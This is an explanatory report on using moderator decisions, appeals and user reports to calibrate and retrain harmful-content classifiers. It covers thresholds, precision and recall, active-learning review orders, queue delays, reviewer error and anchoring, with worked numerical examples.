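# Using moderator and community corrections to calibrate harmful-content classifiers

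## What a harmful-content classifier does and what a correction is

Social networks, forums and newspaper comment sections receive more posts than their staff can read, so many use software to find posts that break their rules against hate, harassment, threats and similar harms. A harmful-content classifier is software that estimates how likely a post is to break such a rule and gives it a score, usually from 0 to 1. The platform decides in advance which scores lead to removal, human review or no action.

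People check some of these decisions. A correction is a human decision that confirms or changes the classifier's decision on a post and that the platform records for later use. Confirmations are included because a record of errors alone would not show how often the classifier is right. Platforms have fed such decisions back into their software for years. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes systems that start with low confidence and become more accurate after thousands of human decisions, though it gives no figure for the improvement. Corrections do not automatically make a classifier more accurate, because people check a small and unrepresentative part of the traffic, can often see the classifier's decision as they do so, and disagree about what counts as harmful.

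### From a post to a score

The older kind of classifier learns from examples. Its developers collect thousands of posts, people label each one harmful or harmless, and training adjusts the model until its output matches the labels. The model never receives the written policy as input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that it has to infer the rule from what the harmful examples have in common, and that it must be retrained when the policy changes.

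Perspective API, a free service from Google's unit Jigsaw, was long the standard scorer of this type. It rates a comment for toxicity, which Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines as rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness likely to drive someone out of a discussion. It also separately scores insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity. Google released it in 2017, and by 2021 it was handling about 500 million requests a day, according to OODA Loop. Jigsaw will end the service on 31 December 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no direct help with migration and cites lower demand for a standalone tool. On the support forum of Discourse, a maker of discussion software, people who ran Perspective on their sites are advised to use general language models instead.

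Those language models take the policy as part of the input. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) states the task formally: given a piece of content C and a policy P, estimate the probability that C violates P. Shieldstral, a small open model that the French company Mistral released in August 2026, shows how a text model arrives at a number. Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* has the operator supply an instruction, the post, and one yes/no question, such as whether the post promotes physical violence. The model may answer only "yes" or "no". Before it answers, it computes a raw value for each word, z_yes and z_no, and the score is

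score = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)).

The score depends only on the difference between the two values. Equal values give 0.5, and a "yes" value that is higher by 1 gives about 0.73. Google's ShieldGemma derives its score from "Yes" and "No" the same way, as *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) describes.

One post can have several scores because each score depends on which harm the classifier is asked about. In Mistral's example, a message that calls someone an idiot and says they will get what is coming to them scores 0.998 for harassment, 0.798 for threats and 0.007 for hate speech against a protected group. If a moderator removes that message without giving a reason, we can't tell from the removal which of the three scores was right.

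Policy-reading models have not replaced trained classifiers, largely because they are expensive to run. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) timed one open model at about 49 posts a minute when its prompt held the full moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. They collected 1.14 billion Bluesky posts over ten months, or about 2,600 a minute, so reading them all as they arrived would take around fifty copies of the model. For some kinds of content, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out what deserves attention and runs the slower model only on that. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a survey by Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), describes a similar arrangement, with language models handling sarcasm, cultural nuance and complicated harassment.

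The cost argument against policy-reading models is weakening. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes one that matched or beat the accuracy of leading general models in seven areas of harm at about 1% of their size. PolicyLM, which the company Musubi released in October 2026, is meant to apply a plain-English policy in under 50 milliseconds, according to *Нові моделі прийняття рішень ШІ можуть змінити модерацію контенту* (Сизов, 2026). But OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform OpenAI's own policy-reading model, which is one reason human labels are still valuable.

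### What the threshold decides

A threshold is the score above which a post is removed, held or sent to a person. Mistral illustrates its effect with a request for a scary story about man-eating monsters, judged for a children's educational site. The request scores 0.531, so the classifier flags it if the threshold is 0.3 or 0.5 but lets it through if the threshold is 0.7.

Large platforms usually use more than one threshold. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes a system that may remove a post automatically when it rates a violation as nearly certain. Less certain cases go to reviewers, ordered by severity, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to be a violation. YouTube also limits automatic action to high-confidence cases and sends other suspect material to people. The posts waiting for a human decision form the review queue. Reviewers therefore see mostly posts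 with mid-range scores, and nobody looks at the lowest-scoring posts or the automatic removals unless someone complains.

A threshold of 0.5 is not inherently better than any other. The model card for PolicyLM, which Baseten hosts, tells users to apply the thresholds that come with the model instead, and to check them on their own traffic if that traffic is not in English.

### Precision, recall and a worked example

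Suppose a platform receives 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier flags 800 of the harmful posts and 990 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,790 | 98,210 | 100,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are harmful, which here is 800 out of 1,790, or about 45%. Recall is the share of harmful posts that the classifier flags, which is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. The other 990 flagged posts are false positives, which are harmless posts that the classifier flags.

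The classifier wrongly flags only 1% of harmless posts, but more than half of its flags are wrong because harmless posts outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. If 2,000 of the 100,000 posts were harmful and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, precision would rise to 62%. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because a program that never flagged anything would classify 99% of posts correctly, compared with 98.8% for this classifier.

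If reviewers read all 1,790 flagged posts and judge every one correctly, they confirm 800 flags and correct 990. They never see the 200 harmful posts the classifier missed, which are among the 98,210 unflagged posts. A reviewer who sampled unflagged posts at random would read about 490 for each harmful one found. Corrections from the queue can therefore measure precision very well but not recall, and a classifier that learns only from them gets no examples of the harmful posts it missed.

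Real systems can have a much larger imbalance between false positives and misses. Majumdar and colleagues drew 1,000 Bluesky posts at random and labelled them by hand, with two researchers judging each post and another settling disagreements. They found 2.7% harmful. Bluesky's own moderation service, which combines automatic and human labels, flagged no harmless posts in this sample (precision 1.00) but missed about seven in eight of the harmful ones (recall 0.12). The perfect precision is weak evidence because it is based on only a handful of flagged posts. In a larger sample of posts that the service had labelled, the researchers judged 16% harmless. The low recall has better support, since 34.6% of 1,000 unlabelled posts chosen for their similarity to labelled ones were also harmful. Reviewers who saw only the posts Bluesky had flagged could not have detected these misses.

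### Two meanings of calibration

In statistics, a classifier is calibrated when its scores match observed frequencies, so about 70% of the posts it scores 0.7 turn out to be harmful, and about 10% of those it scores 0.1. In the worked example, only 45% of the flagged posts were harmful, so either the platform had set its threshold below 0.5 or the scores were too high.

Calibration is different from the ability to tell harmful posts from harmless ones. If 1,000 of 100,000 posts are harmful, a program that gives every post a score of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the harmful ones. A classifier may also rank posts in nearly the right order while all of its scores are too high.

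*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tests Jev, a model that returns a choice and a confidence value instead of text. Jev was at least 0.8 confident in its decisions on 71.9% of the Bluesky posts, and 94.3% of those decisions were correct. On a set of Reddit comments, it had to name the community rule that each comment broke or decide that the comment broke none. It was at least 0.8 confident in 41.0% of these cases, but only 67.6% of those decisions were correct. If its confidence had been calibrated, at least 80% would have been. A platform that chose 0.8 as its cut-off for automating decisions on material like the Bluesky posts, then used the same cut-off on material like the Reddit comments, would automate many errors.

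People who run moderation systems also use "calibration" more loosely, to mean fitting a classifier to a community's standards. Majumdar and colleagues write that a well-calibrated system should avoid over-flagging benign content, which is a point about false positives. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) uses both senses, referring to a calibrated probability and also describing how the developers calibrated strictness for each source of training data. A classifier can be calibrated in the statistical sense and still fit a community badly. On a gaming forum whose members trade insults as a form of friendship, for example, a general audience might find 70% of the posts scored 0.7 abusive, while the forum's moderators would remove only 10% of them. The scores would be calibrated to the general audience's labels but not fitted to the forum's standards. "Fitting" is the better word for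 the looser sense because it reserves "calibration" for the statistical one.

### The kinds of correction

Corrections reach a platform by several routes, and each route exposes a different sort of error.

| Kind | What happens | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Moderator removal | A moderator takes a post down | A correct flag, or a miss if the classifier had not flagged the post |
| Approval | A moderator keeps a post | A false positive, if the classifier had flagged the post |
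| Relabelling with a reason | A reviewer changes the category and explains why | Which rule the post breaks, or what made it look harmful |
| Appeal | Usually the author contests a removal | A possible false positive among the removals |
| User report | A reader complains about a visible post | A possible miss |
| False-positive report | Someone disputes a flag or a score | A possible false positive, even where the post stayed up |

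The word "possible" matters in the last three rows because an appeal or a report is a claim, which becomes a correction once a person has ruled on it. YouTube, for example, acts on videos that users flag only after a trained reviewer has looked at them. Appeals can also expose misses, since some concern content that a platform left up. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, accepts such cases as well as those about content taken down, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Perspective had a function through which users could submit the score they thought a comment should have had, according to ModsysML's *Google*, a third-party copy of Google's documentation.

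In the worked example, approvals reveal the 990 false positives. To find the 200 misses, the platform depends on user reports, moderators who come across a post by chance, or a random audit, in which people review posts sampled from all traffic.

A second opinion from another machine is not a correction in this sense, and the distinction has begun to matter in practice. *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese summary of *Financial Times* reporting, says that language models had taken over about half of Meta's human review requests by June 2026. Appeals still usually went to people. In November, Meta staff complained that the new systems misread nuance, especially outside English, and removed posts that they should have left alone. Meta answered that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations (Harrison Dupré,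 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Both accounts could be true, since average performance can improve while performance on hard cases gets worse. A log of review decisions can no longer be assumed to consist of human judgements, so anyone who wants to learn from it needs to know who or what made each decision.

### What a correction can change

The easiest response to a batch of corrections is to leave the model alone and change the score or the threshold. In the worked example, a higher threshold might cut the flags from 1,790 to 900, of which 600 are harmful. Precision would rise to 67% and recall would fall to 60%. Mark Zuckerberg announced a change of this type in January 2025, when he said that Meta would require "much higher confidence" before its filters took content down (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*).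 However, moving a threshold cannot reorder posts. If a veiled threat scores 0.2 and a harmless joke scores 0.6, any threshold low enough to flag the threat also flags the joke.

Retraining the classifier can change how it ranks posts. It adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that turn a text into a score, so that the corrected posts and others like them get different scores. Retraining takes computing time and many labels, and wrong labels affect the weights along with the right ones.

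With a policy-reading model, another option is to change the examples or instructions the model consults without changing its weights. Majumdar and colleagues found that adding detailed enforcement rules to a bare list of categories roughly halved how often models flagged posts, and improved a combined measure of precision and recall by up to 25%. A moderator can make such an edit in minutes, but the model may not follow it. According to PolicyLM's model card, the model applies a custom policy as a whole and does not reliably respond to a change in a single clause.

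## Choosing which posts people review

Reviewers can read only a small part of a platform's traffic, so the way posts are chosen for review determines what the classifier can learn from their corrections. In Majumdar and colleagues' Bluesky samples, the share of harmful posts ranged from about 3% among random posts to 84% among posts the platform had already labelled.

A review queue can be full of harmful posts and still include none that the classifier missed. Suppose the platform in the earlier worked example, with 1,000 harmful posts in 100,000, has time for 1,000 reviews. If people review random posts, they will find about ten harmful ones, two of which the classifier missed, and about ten false positives. The other 980 or so will be harmless posts that the classifier correctly left unflagged. If they review 1,000 flagged posts instead, they will find about 450 harmful posts and 550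 false positives, but none of the harmful posts that the classifier missed.

Each review settles what happens to the post and gives the classifier a label to learn from. A review order that suits one purpose may not suit the other, and the studies below differ in which they measure. Choosing posts to improve the classifier is called active learning. The current model selects the posts whose labels seem most useful, people label them, the model trains on the results, and the cycle repeats.

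### The main rules

The simplest rule is to have people review the highest-scoring posts first. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, described it as widely used. It removes the most likely violations soonest, but it is a weaker way to teach the classifier because the top of the list fills up with posts much like those the classifier already recognises. Reviewers can find only false positives there, so their corrections can only lower scores.

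Another rule puts the most uncertain posts first. If p is the score, Kivlichan and colleagues measure uncertainty as

u = p × (1 − p).

If the score p is the probability that a post is harmful, the variance of its label is p(1 − p), which is highest, at 0.25, when the score is 0.5 and falls to 0.09 at scores of 0.1 and 0.9. Labeling posts with scores near 0.5 helps the model learn whether to classify such posts as harmful. But people may disagree about posts of that kind, in which case more labels will not help much. More labels do help if the scores are near 0.5 because the training data had too few similar posts, such as ones with new slang or deliberate misspellings.

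Choosing posts by uncertainty misses confident mistakes, such as a coded threat that scores 0.02, as a harmless post would. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) found that how common these mistakes are depends partly on who labelled the training data. On German TikTok comments about immigration, 2% to 14% of errors had a confidence above 0.9 when classifiers learned from human labels, compared with 11% to 39% when they learned from a language model's labels. A platform that trains on machine labels and sends only uncertain posts to people will therefore overlook more of its errors.

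Large platforms also rank by consequences. Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *QUEST*, a simulator of Facebook's review system, describe a "review value" that rises with a post's predicted views and severity and falls with the time a review takes. One of the formulas they tried was

priority = predicted views × max(1, w₁p₁, w₂p₂, w₃p₃),

where the three p's are the probabilities that a post concerns civic matters, health or COVID-19, and the w's are weights that managers choose. A post with 10,000 predicted views and a 0.5 probability of being about health gets a priority of 20,000 if the health weight is 4. In the simulations, a weight of about 4 achieved at least half of the possible gain in coverage of these topics, at a modest cost to coverage of widely seen posts in general. This is a sensible way to limit harm. It probably does little for learning, since the size of a post's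 audience has no obvious connection with whether the classifier has misjudged it.

A random sample has the same make-up as the traffic, so platforms need random audits to estimate how much harmful content they miss. But random sampling is a very slow way to collect training examples of rare harms. OpenAI found hateful threats in 0.017% of the user prompts it sampled, so a reviewer would need to read nearly 6,000 random prompts, on average, to find one.

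Because each rule has a blind spot, working systems often mix them.

### OpenAI's experiment of 2022

OpenAI's moderation classifier is the best-documented example of mixing selection methods. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company chose texts for its annotators to label. OpenAI first drew a large random sample from its production traffic, masked personal information and scored every text with the latest model. It then made three selections in parallel: texts chosen at random, texts that scored above a threshold in each category, and texts that scored closest to 0.5. Finally, it pooled the selections and weighted each group of texts by the square root of the group's size, so that common kinds of text would not crowd out the others. A group 100 times as large as another had only ten times the weight.

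To test whether the mixture was worth using, the researchers ran the same training procedure once with it and once with random selection. Both runs started from 6,000 labelled examples from public data. In each of three rounds, the current model scored 500,000 production texts, the selection rule picked about 2,000 of them, and people labelled those texts, which were then added to the training set. The researchers tested each model on about 5,500 other production texts.

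About 40% of the texts that the mixture selected were harmful in at least one category, against 3.4% of the random ones. The gain varied by category:

| Category | Share in random selection | Share in mixed selection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |
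| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 |
| Hate with threats or calls for violence | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1 |

At these rates, 2,000 randomly chosen texts would include about three hateful ones, compared with about 62 in 2,000 selected texts. Training on the selected texts also improved the classifier more than training on random ones in all eight categories, and up to ten times as much in the rare ones, on a measure that combines precision and recall across all thresholds.

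The direction of the result is convincing, but the tenfold figure is less certain. If the 5,500 test texts were drawn at random, only about five would have concerned self-harm, and a score based on so few examples can vary widely. The experiment also compared the whole mixture with random selection, so it doesn't show how much the high-scoring texts and the uncertain ones each contributed.

Even with better selection, the labels still needed checking. Markov and colleagues periodically split the training set in two, trained a model on each half and had each model score the half it had not seen. They flagged texts where the score contradicted the human label, and people audited a random portion of them. If more than 30% of the audited texts had wrong labels, annotators relabelled all the flagged texts. This method catches isolated mistakes but is much less likely to catch those that annotators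 make consistently, because both models will have learned them.

OpenAI also had to choose which of the annotators' decisions to audit. Random choice worked badly there too, because overall agreement looks high when most texts are harmless, just as overall accuracy does. For each category, the auditors instead checked ten texts that annotators had labelled harmful and ten that the model had scored above 0.5.

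A classifier can learn the wrong pattern from correctly labelled examples. An OpenAI model rated the phrase "all immigrants" on its own as hateful, probably because 17 of the 21 training examples that contained it were hateful. An earlier version of the model had rated "black women" as hateful with high confidence. To find such phrases, the researchers deleted words one at a time from each training text until its score fell below 0.8, then examined what had kept the score high. On average this cut a text from about 722 characters to 16. Around 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe. The rest included full stops and other irrelevant symbols, and long passages that the model seemed to have memorised.

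To fix this, the researchers added synthetic examples that separated the group from the insult. They filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with the names of groups in some cases and objects in others, so that the model had to learn that neither a group's name nor an insult was enough on its own to make text hateful. Adding 69,000 of these examples raised the hate category's score on the combined measure from 0.417 to 0.551. The same problem could arise in any review queue that selects posts by score. If reviewers see a phrase only in posts that the classifier already rates as hateful, they never see the harmless uses that would correct the classifier.

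### Changing the review order or the model

OpenAI measured how a selection rule affects what the classifier learns. Kivlichan and colleagues, who worked at Google and Jigsaw, measured how well a selection rule helps moderators fix decisions as they happen. They trained classifiers on 200,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, then tested them on Wikipedia comments and on a million comments from about 50 news sites. They compared five ways of estimating uncertainty, two ways of training, and two review orders, highest score first and most uncertain first. Simulated moderators reviewed between 0.1% and 20% of the comments and were always right.

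The gain from review follows a simple formula:

accuracy after review = model's accuracy + (share reviewed × share of reviewed posts that the model had wrong).

If a classifier gets 92% of comments right, and people review 10% of all comments and correct the 40% of those that it got wrong, accuracy rises to 96%. The researchers call the share of reviewed comments that the classifier got wrong "review efficiency", and it depends on which comments people review first. Putting uncertain comments first raised it by more than 30 percentage points, though the advantage shrank as people reviewed more. On Wikipedia, changing the review order helped the combined system separate toxic from harmless comments more than any change to the model did, at every review share the researchers tried.

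The researchers concluded that teams who work only on the model miss the larger opportunity. Their evidence is strongest on Wikipedia, where the test comments resembled the training data. On the news comments, a training method that gives more weight to difficult examples also brought a large improvement, so the choice of model mattered there too. On Wikipedia, once people reviewed more than about 10% of comments, starting with the highest scores gave better overall accuracy than starting with the most uncertain ones. This is probably because the classifiers produced more false positives than misses, so a team that reads enough flagged posts will eventually correct most of the errors.

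### What it costs to find most of the harmful posts

Lawyers faced a similar problem before platforms did, because large lawsuits require them to find nearly all the relevant documents among huge numbers of irrelevant ones. Since the early 2000s they have used technology-assisted review (TAR). In this method, a model repeatedly learns from the documents people have read and picks the next ones for them to read. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *TAR on Social Media*, tried it on two already labeled datasets, one of 115,737 Wikipedia comments and one of 61,232 exchanges from the question-and-answer site ASKfm.

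Each run began with one harmful and one harmless example. A simple model based on word counts then chose batches of 100 or 200 posts at random, by highest score or by uncertainty, until it had 8,002 labels. The researchers measured how many posts people would have to read to find 80% of the harmful ones, counting both the posts used for training and any more they would then have to read from the top of the model's ranking. The table gives the reduction in this number compared with training on randomly chosen posts, for batches of 100.

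| Posts labelled | Wikipedia, highest score | Wikipedia, most uncertain | ASKfm, highest score | ASKfm, most uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 202 | −15% | 1% | −5% | −5% |
| 2,002 | 2% | 39% | 15% | 16% |
| 8,002 | 45% | 55% | 28% | 28% |

For Wikipedia, the number of comments people had to read fell from about 47,100 when the training comments were chosen at random to 21,100 when they were chosen by the model's uncertainty. Without a model, reading a random 80% of the comments would have meant reading 92,590.

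Choosing the highest-scoring posts was worse than choosing at random in the early rounds, when the model knew almost nothing and its top scores meant little. On common harms, it also kept selecting near-duplicates. For rare harms, the two active rules behaved almost identically because the model was unsure about even the highest-scoring posts. For one kind of attack that made up 0.19% of the Wikipedia comments, costs began to rise again after about 45 batches because further labels cost more than they saved.

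A platform would probably save less than this. Yang and colleagues knew from the existing labels exactly when they had reached 80%, while a platform would need people to label a random sample to estimate it. Their collection was also fixed, whereas new posts keep arriving on a platform, and harmful ones do damage while they wait for review.

### When reviewers cannot keep up

A small increase in work can cause a large delay when reviewers are already busy. Makhijani and colleagues simulated moving one queue to a review centre in Texas. The available reviewing time stayed at 1,660 hours, while the work rose from 1,601 hours to 1,653. The average wait rose from 189 seconds to 1,343 (about 22 minutes). Sending one more uncertain post to review therefore delays every post behind it, an effect that the studies above leave out.

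*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) takes the review queue into account when choosing which posts people review. The usual method sets two fixed thresholds and sends the posts between them to reviewers. When many borderline posts arrive at once, the queue grows and users see harmful posts before reviewers do. When few arrive, reviewers sit idle while the machine misjudges posts just outside the thresholds. Fixed thresholds also use only the average harm of each kind of post. Reviewing a kind that is harmless on average but includes a few terrible cases can be worth more than reviewing one that is borderline on average but so uniform that either decision does little damage.

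Their rule sends a post to review if

β × r × ℓ ≥ Q.

Here r is the loss per hour, say, that the platform should expect if it follows the machine's decision, ℓ is the number of hours the post will stay in circulation, Q is the number of posts of the same kind already waiting, and β is a weight. Suppose β is 0.5 and r is 0.3. A post that will circulate for 100 hours joins the queue if at most 15 posts of its kind are waiting, because 0.5 × 0.3 × 100 = 15. A post that will circulate for ten hours joins only if at most one is waiting. The total expected loss a post needs in order to join, r × ℓ, rises and falls with the length of the queue, so nobody has to reset a threshold.

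In a simulation where staffing dropped from nine reviewers to two for a fifth of the time, the rule's losses stayed close to the benchmark. Rules that ignored the length of the queue did much worse, including one that adjusted to every change in arrivals and staffing.

A busy queue can also stop the classifier from learning. In another simulation, one kind of post was harmful half the time and circulated for ten times as long as a second kind, which was harmful 95% of the time. The platform knew neither figure at the start. One version of the rule used high estimates for poorly understood posts but put no value on labels in themselves. It sent no posts of the second kind to reviewers in 100,000 periods. The first kind always had the longer queue and took all the reviewers' time, so the system never learned that it should remove the second. Meta's method for combining risk scores uses a similar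 kind of optimistic estimate, according to Lykouris and Weng.

One proposed solution is a second queue for posts that are reviewed mainly for the label they provide. A post enters this queue when the evidence does not yet show whether posts of its kind are harmful on balance. The queue holds one post at a time, so it takes little review capacity, but reviewers see that post before all others. With this queue, the system identified the harmful kind of post early. The model assumes that reviewers never make mistakes and that the platform knows how long each post will circulate. No platform has reported a live test of it.

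### Whether results from 2026 bear this out

Recent evidence supports concentrating human review on doubtful posts, but it gives less support to the belief that these posts make the best training data.

Hakimi and colleagues tested the second point directly. They started classifiers on 30 labelled comments and added 50 in each of ten rounds. They tried four active-learning rules with four language models and repeated each set-up ten times. No rule reliably beat random selection. Choosing the most uncertain comments came closest. With human labels, it beat random selection on all four models, but only by 0.002 to 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1.

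This need not contradict OpenAI's result. A language model had already reduced 278,000 comments to the 26,000 that concerned immigration, and about 22% of the human-labelled test comments were hostile to immigrants. Random selection finds plenty of examples in a pool like that, but it found very few in OpenAI's traffic, where 3.4% of texts were harmful across all categories together. Hakimi and colleagues warn that their finding may not hold for unfiltered posts. Another reason it differs from Yang and colleagues' result is that their cost measure credits a selection rule for every harmful post it finds during training, as well as for the quality of the final model.

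The best production figures come from Pinterest, but they concern low-quality content, so they apply to hate and harassment only by analogy. In *PinSieve*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which cheap models settle the easy items and a more capable model scores the doubtful ones. Items that score below a threshold pass automatically, and people review the rest. The new model passed 42% of the doubtful items without review, up from 20%, with a slightly lower estimated miss rate. Reviewers' productivity rose by 25.7% and costs fell by 16.2%. The previous system had worked on the same doubtful items, so the gain came from a better model, not a new review order. The results show that the arrangement works at scale, but not whether Kivlichan and colleagues were right about which change matters more.

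Gao and colleagues also used six months of Pinterest's records to test which reviewed items to retrain on. They measured the share of low-quality items the model would miss if the lower-scoring half of items passed automatically. In the final month, the share was about the same after retraining on random items (15.6%) as on uncertain ones (16.0%), but it rose to 71.9% after retraining only on items the model had got wrong. Random scoring would have missed about 50%, so this last model had started to rank items backwards. A plausible reason is that in a batch containing only mistakes, every item the old model rated good is bad. A platform that saves only the decisions its moderators overturn is building this kind of training set.

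The best result came from mixing representative, uncertain and recent items within limits. The software accepted a batch only if its share of low-quality items and its spread of scores were close to those of normal traffic. Otherwise, it added more representative items. Averaged over the monthly tests, the miss rate was 21.7% without retraining, 17.7% with random items and 13.3% with the limited mixture. Pinterest had tested this only on past data and had not yet deployed it.

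## When a reviewer's correction is better than the machine's label

Kivlichan and colleagues' simulated moderators were always right, so their reviews could only improve the results. Real reviewers miss some of the classifier's errors and overturn some of its correct decisions. Whether their corrections improve the labels depends on how often they make each mistake and how often the classifier was wrong.

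### The condition for a gain

Let e be the share of reviewed posts that the classifier labels wrongly, r the share of those errors that reviewers fix, and w the share of correct labels that reviewers wrongly overturn. After review, the share of wrong labels is

e × (1 − r) + w × (1 − e).

The first term counts the errors that reviewers missed and the second counts the errors they added. The total is lower than e only if

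r × e > w × (1 − e).

Suppose reviewers check 1,000 posts, of which the classifier mislabeled 100 (e = 10%), and fix 70 of those errors (r = 70%). If they also overturn 5% of the 900 correct labels, they add 45 errors, and the total falls from 100 to 75. If they fix the same 70 errors but overturn 10% of the correct labels, they add 90 errors, and the total rises to 120.

A more accurate classifier leaves less room for reviewer error. The table shows the highest w at which reviewers who fix 70% of the classifier's errors break even.

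| Classifier's error rate (e) | Errors fixed per 1,000 posts | Break-even w |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 140 | 17.5% |
| 10% | 70 | 7.8% |
| 5% | 35 | 3.7% |
| 2% | 14 | 1.4% |
| 1% | 7 | 0.7% |

A team that improved an old classifier's labels can therefore make a better classifier's labels worse without any change in its own work.

When labels are simply "harmful" or "harmless", the condition holds exactly when reviewers are right about more than half of the decisions they overturn, which is easier to check. In the first case above, reviewers overturn 115 labels, 70 of them rightly. In the second, they overturn 160, 90 of them wrongly. A platform can test this by asking experts to judge a sample of overturned posts without telling them which label came from the classifier. Even in the first case, 39% of the corrections are wrong, which is a lot of noise for a classifier that retrains on them.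 The share of decisions that reviewers overturn is also a poor estimate of the classifier's error rate, since it is 11.5% in the first case and 16% in the second, when the true rate is 10%.

If a reviewer judges each post without seeing the classifier's label, and is equally accurate on all kinds of post, the reviewer's label is better on average only if the reviewer is more accurate than the classifier. A reviewer who is right 85% of the time improves on a classifier that is right 80% of the time but does worse than one that is right 90% of the time.

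All of this counts every error equally. A platform that considers a missed threat far worse than a wrongly removed joke may accept more errors overall to miss fewer threats.

### Sending reviewers posts that are probably wrong

The e in the condition is the error rate among the posts people review, which can be very different from the rate in all traffic. In the earlier example of 100,000 posts, the classifier makes 1,190 errors, or about 1.2%. If people reviewed everything and fixed 70% of the errors, they would add more errors than they removed if they also overturned more than about 0.8% of the correct labels. Among the 1,790 flagged posts, however, 55% of the labels are wrong. If the same reviewers checked only these posts, they could overturn as many as 86% of the correct flags and still reduce the number of errors.

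*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (Rahman, Imran and Damevski, 2026) describes a system that looks for labels likely to be wrong. On GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code, hostility is often indirect. A small language model labelled each conversation as toxic or not and scored it from 0 to 10 on eight scales, including rising tension, subtle criticism and hostility towards code. A second, much simpler model then learned which combinations of scores tended to go with wrong labels. The researchers trained and tested it on 898 conversations that people had already labelled.

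The second model flagged 80 of the 898 conversations. About 54 of those labels (68%) were wrong, compared with roughly 9% of labels in the whole set. Errors were so common in the flagged batch that reviewers who fixed 70% of them would fix more labels than they broke, even if they also overturned every correct label in the batch. However, about 24 errors remained among the 818 conversations that the model did not flag.

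Two more obvious ways of finding errors did badly. At the best cut-off, the language model's stated confidence picked out only 15 conversations, six of them wrongly labelled. The researchers also ran a second language model and looked at the 87 conversations on which the two disagreed. The first model was wrong on only about four of these, probably fewer than in a random 87. This result comes from a single pair of small models, but it is a reason not to assume that when two models disagree, the one in use is wrong.

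### Anchoring

A reviewer's r and w also depend on what the screen shows. Seeing the machine's label makes reviewers more likely to accept it, whether it is right or wrong. This effect, called anchoring, tends to lower both r and w.

Showing reviewers the classifier's label can improve the final labels but make the classifier look more accurate than it is. Suppose the reviewers who turned 100 errors into 120 now see the classifier's label, and this cuts r from 70% to 40% and w from 10% to 2%. They miss 60 errors and add 18, for a total of 78. But they overturn only 58 of the 1,000 labels, so the classifier's error rate appears to be 5.8% when it is actually 10%.

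Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this inflation in a preregistered experiment, publishing their hypotheses beforehand. They collected more than 7,000 annotations from 410 crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. In the main task, five people marked the themes in each of 200 excerpts from community conversations about vaccine decisions in New York. Some participants worked unaided. Others saw themes suggested by a language model, presented as plain text, as text that named AI as the source, or as answers already highlighted on the form.

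When people worked unaided, the majority's labels overlapped with GPT-4's suggestions by 40%. When people saw the suggestions, the overlap was between 81% and 87%, depending on how the form presented them. The researchers then scored the same GPT-4 answers against each set of human labels, as a developer would when testing a classifier. On a combined measure of precision and recall, GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones.

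The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show. The number of excerpts in which a majority found the theme of basing decisions on data was four without suggestions and 19 with them. People did not work faster with suggestions, although they also had to answer an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. They reported more confidence in their answers.

The experiment cannshow which labels were better, because the only standard was the majority label from unaided people, and people often disagreed about these themes. It also did not involve harmful posts or trained moderators. The inflated score is still a serious warning for platforms, because a review queue that displays the classifier's decision has the same design as the experiment.

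In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring r and w directly. They showed 2,784 crowdworkers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a suggested figure, "according to the AI", and the crowdworkers had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and planted errors in some. They measured undercorrection, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted (1 − r), and overcorrection, the share of correct suggestions that people rejected (w).

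How many errors people caught depended heavily on the kind of error. They caught 82% of mistyped figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they could spot only by understanding the rules in the instructions. For one table with a correct but technically difficult suggestion, only 21% of people answered correctly. A single r or w for a whole moderation team could hide similar differences, such as good results on obvious insults and bad ones on posts whose label depends on a definition in the policy.

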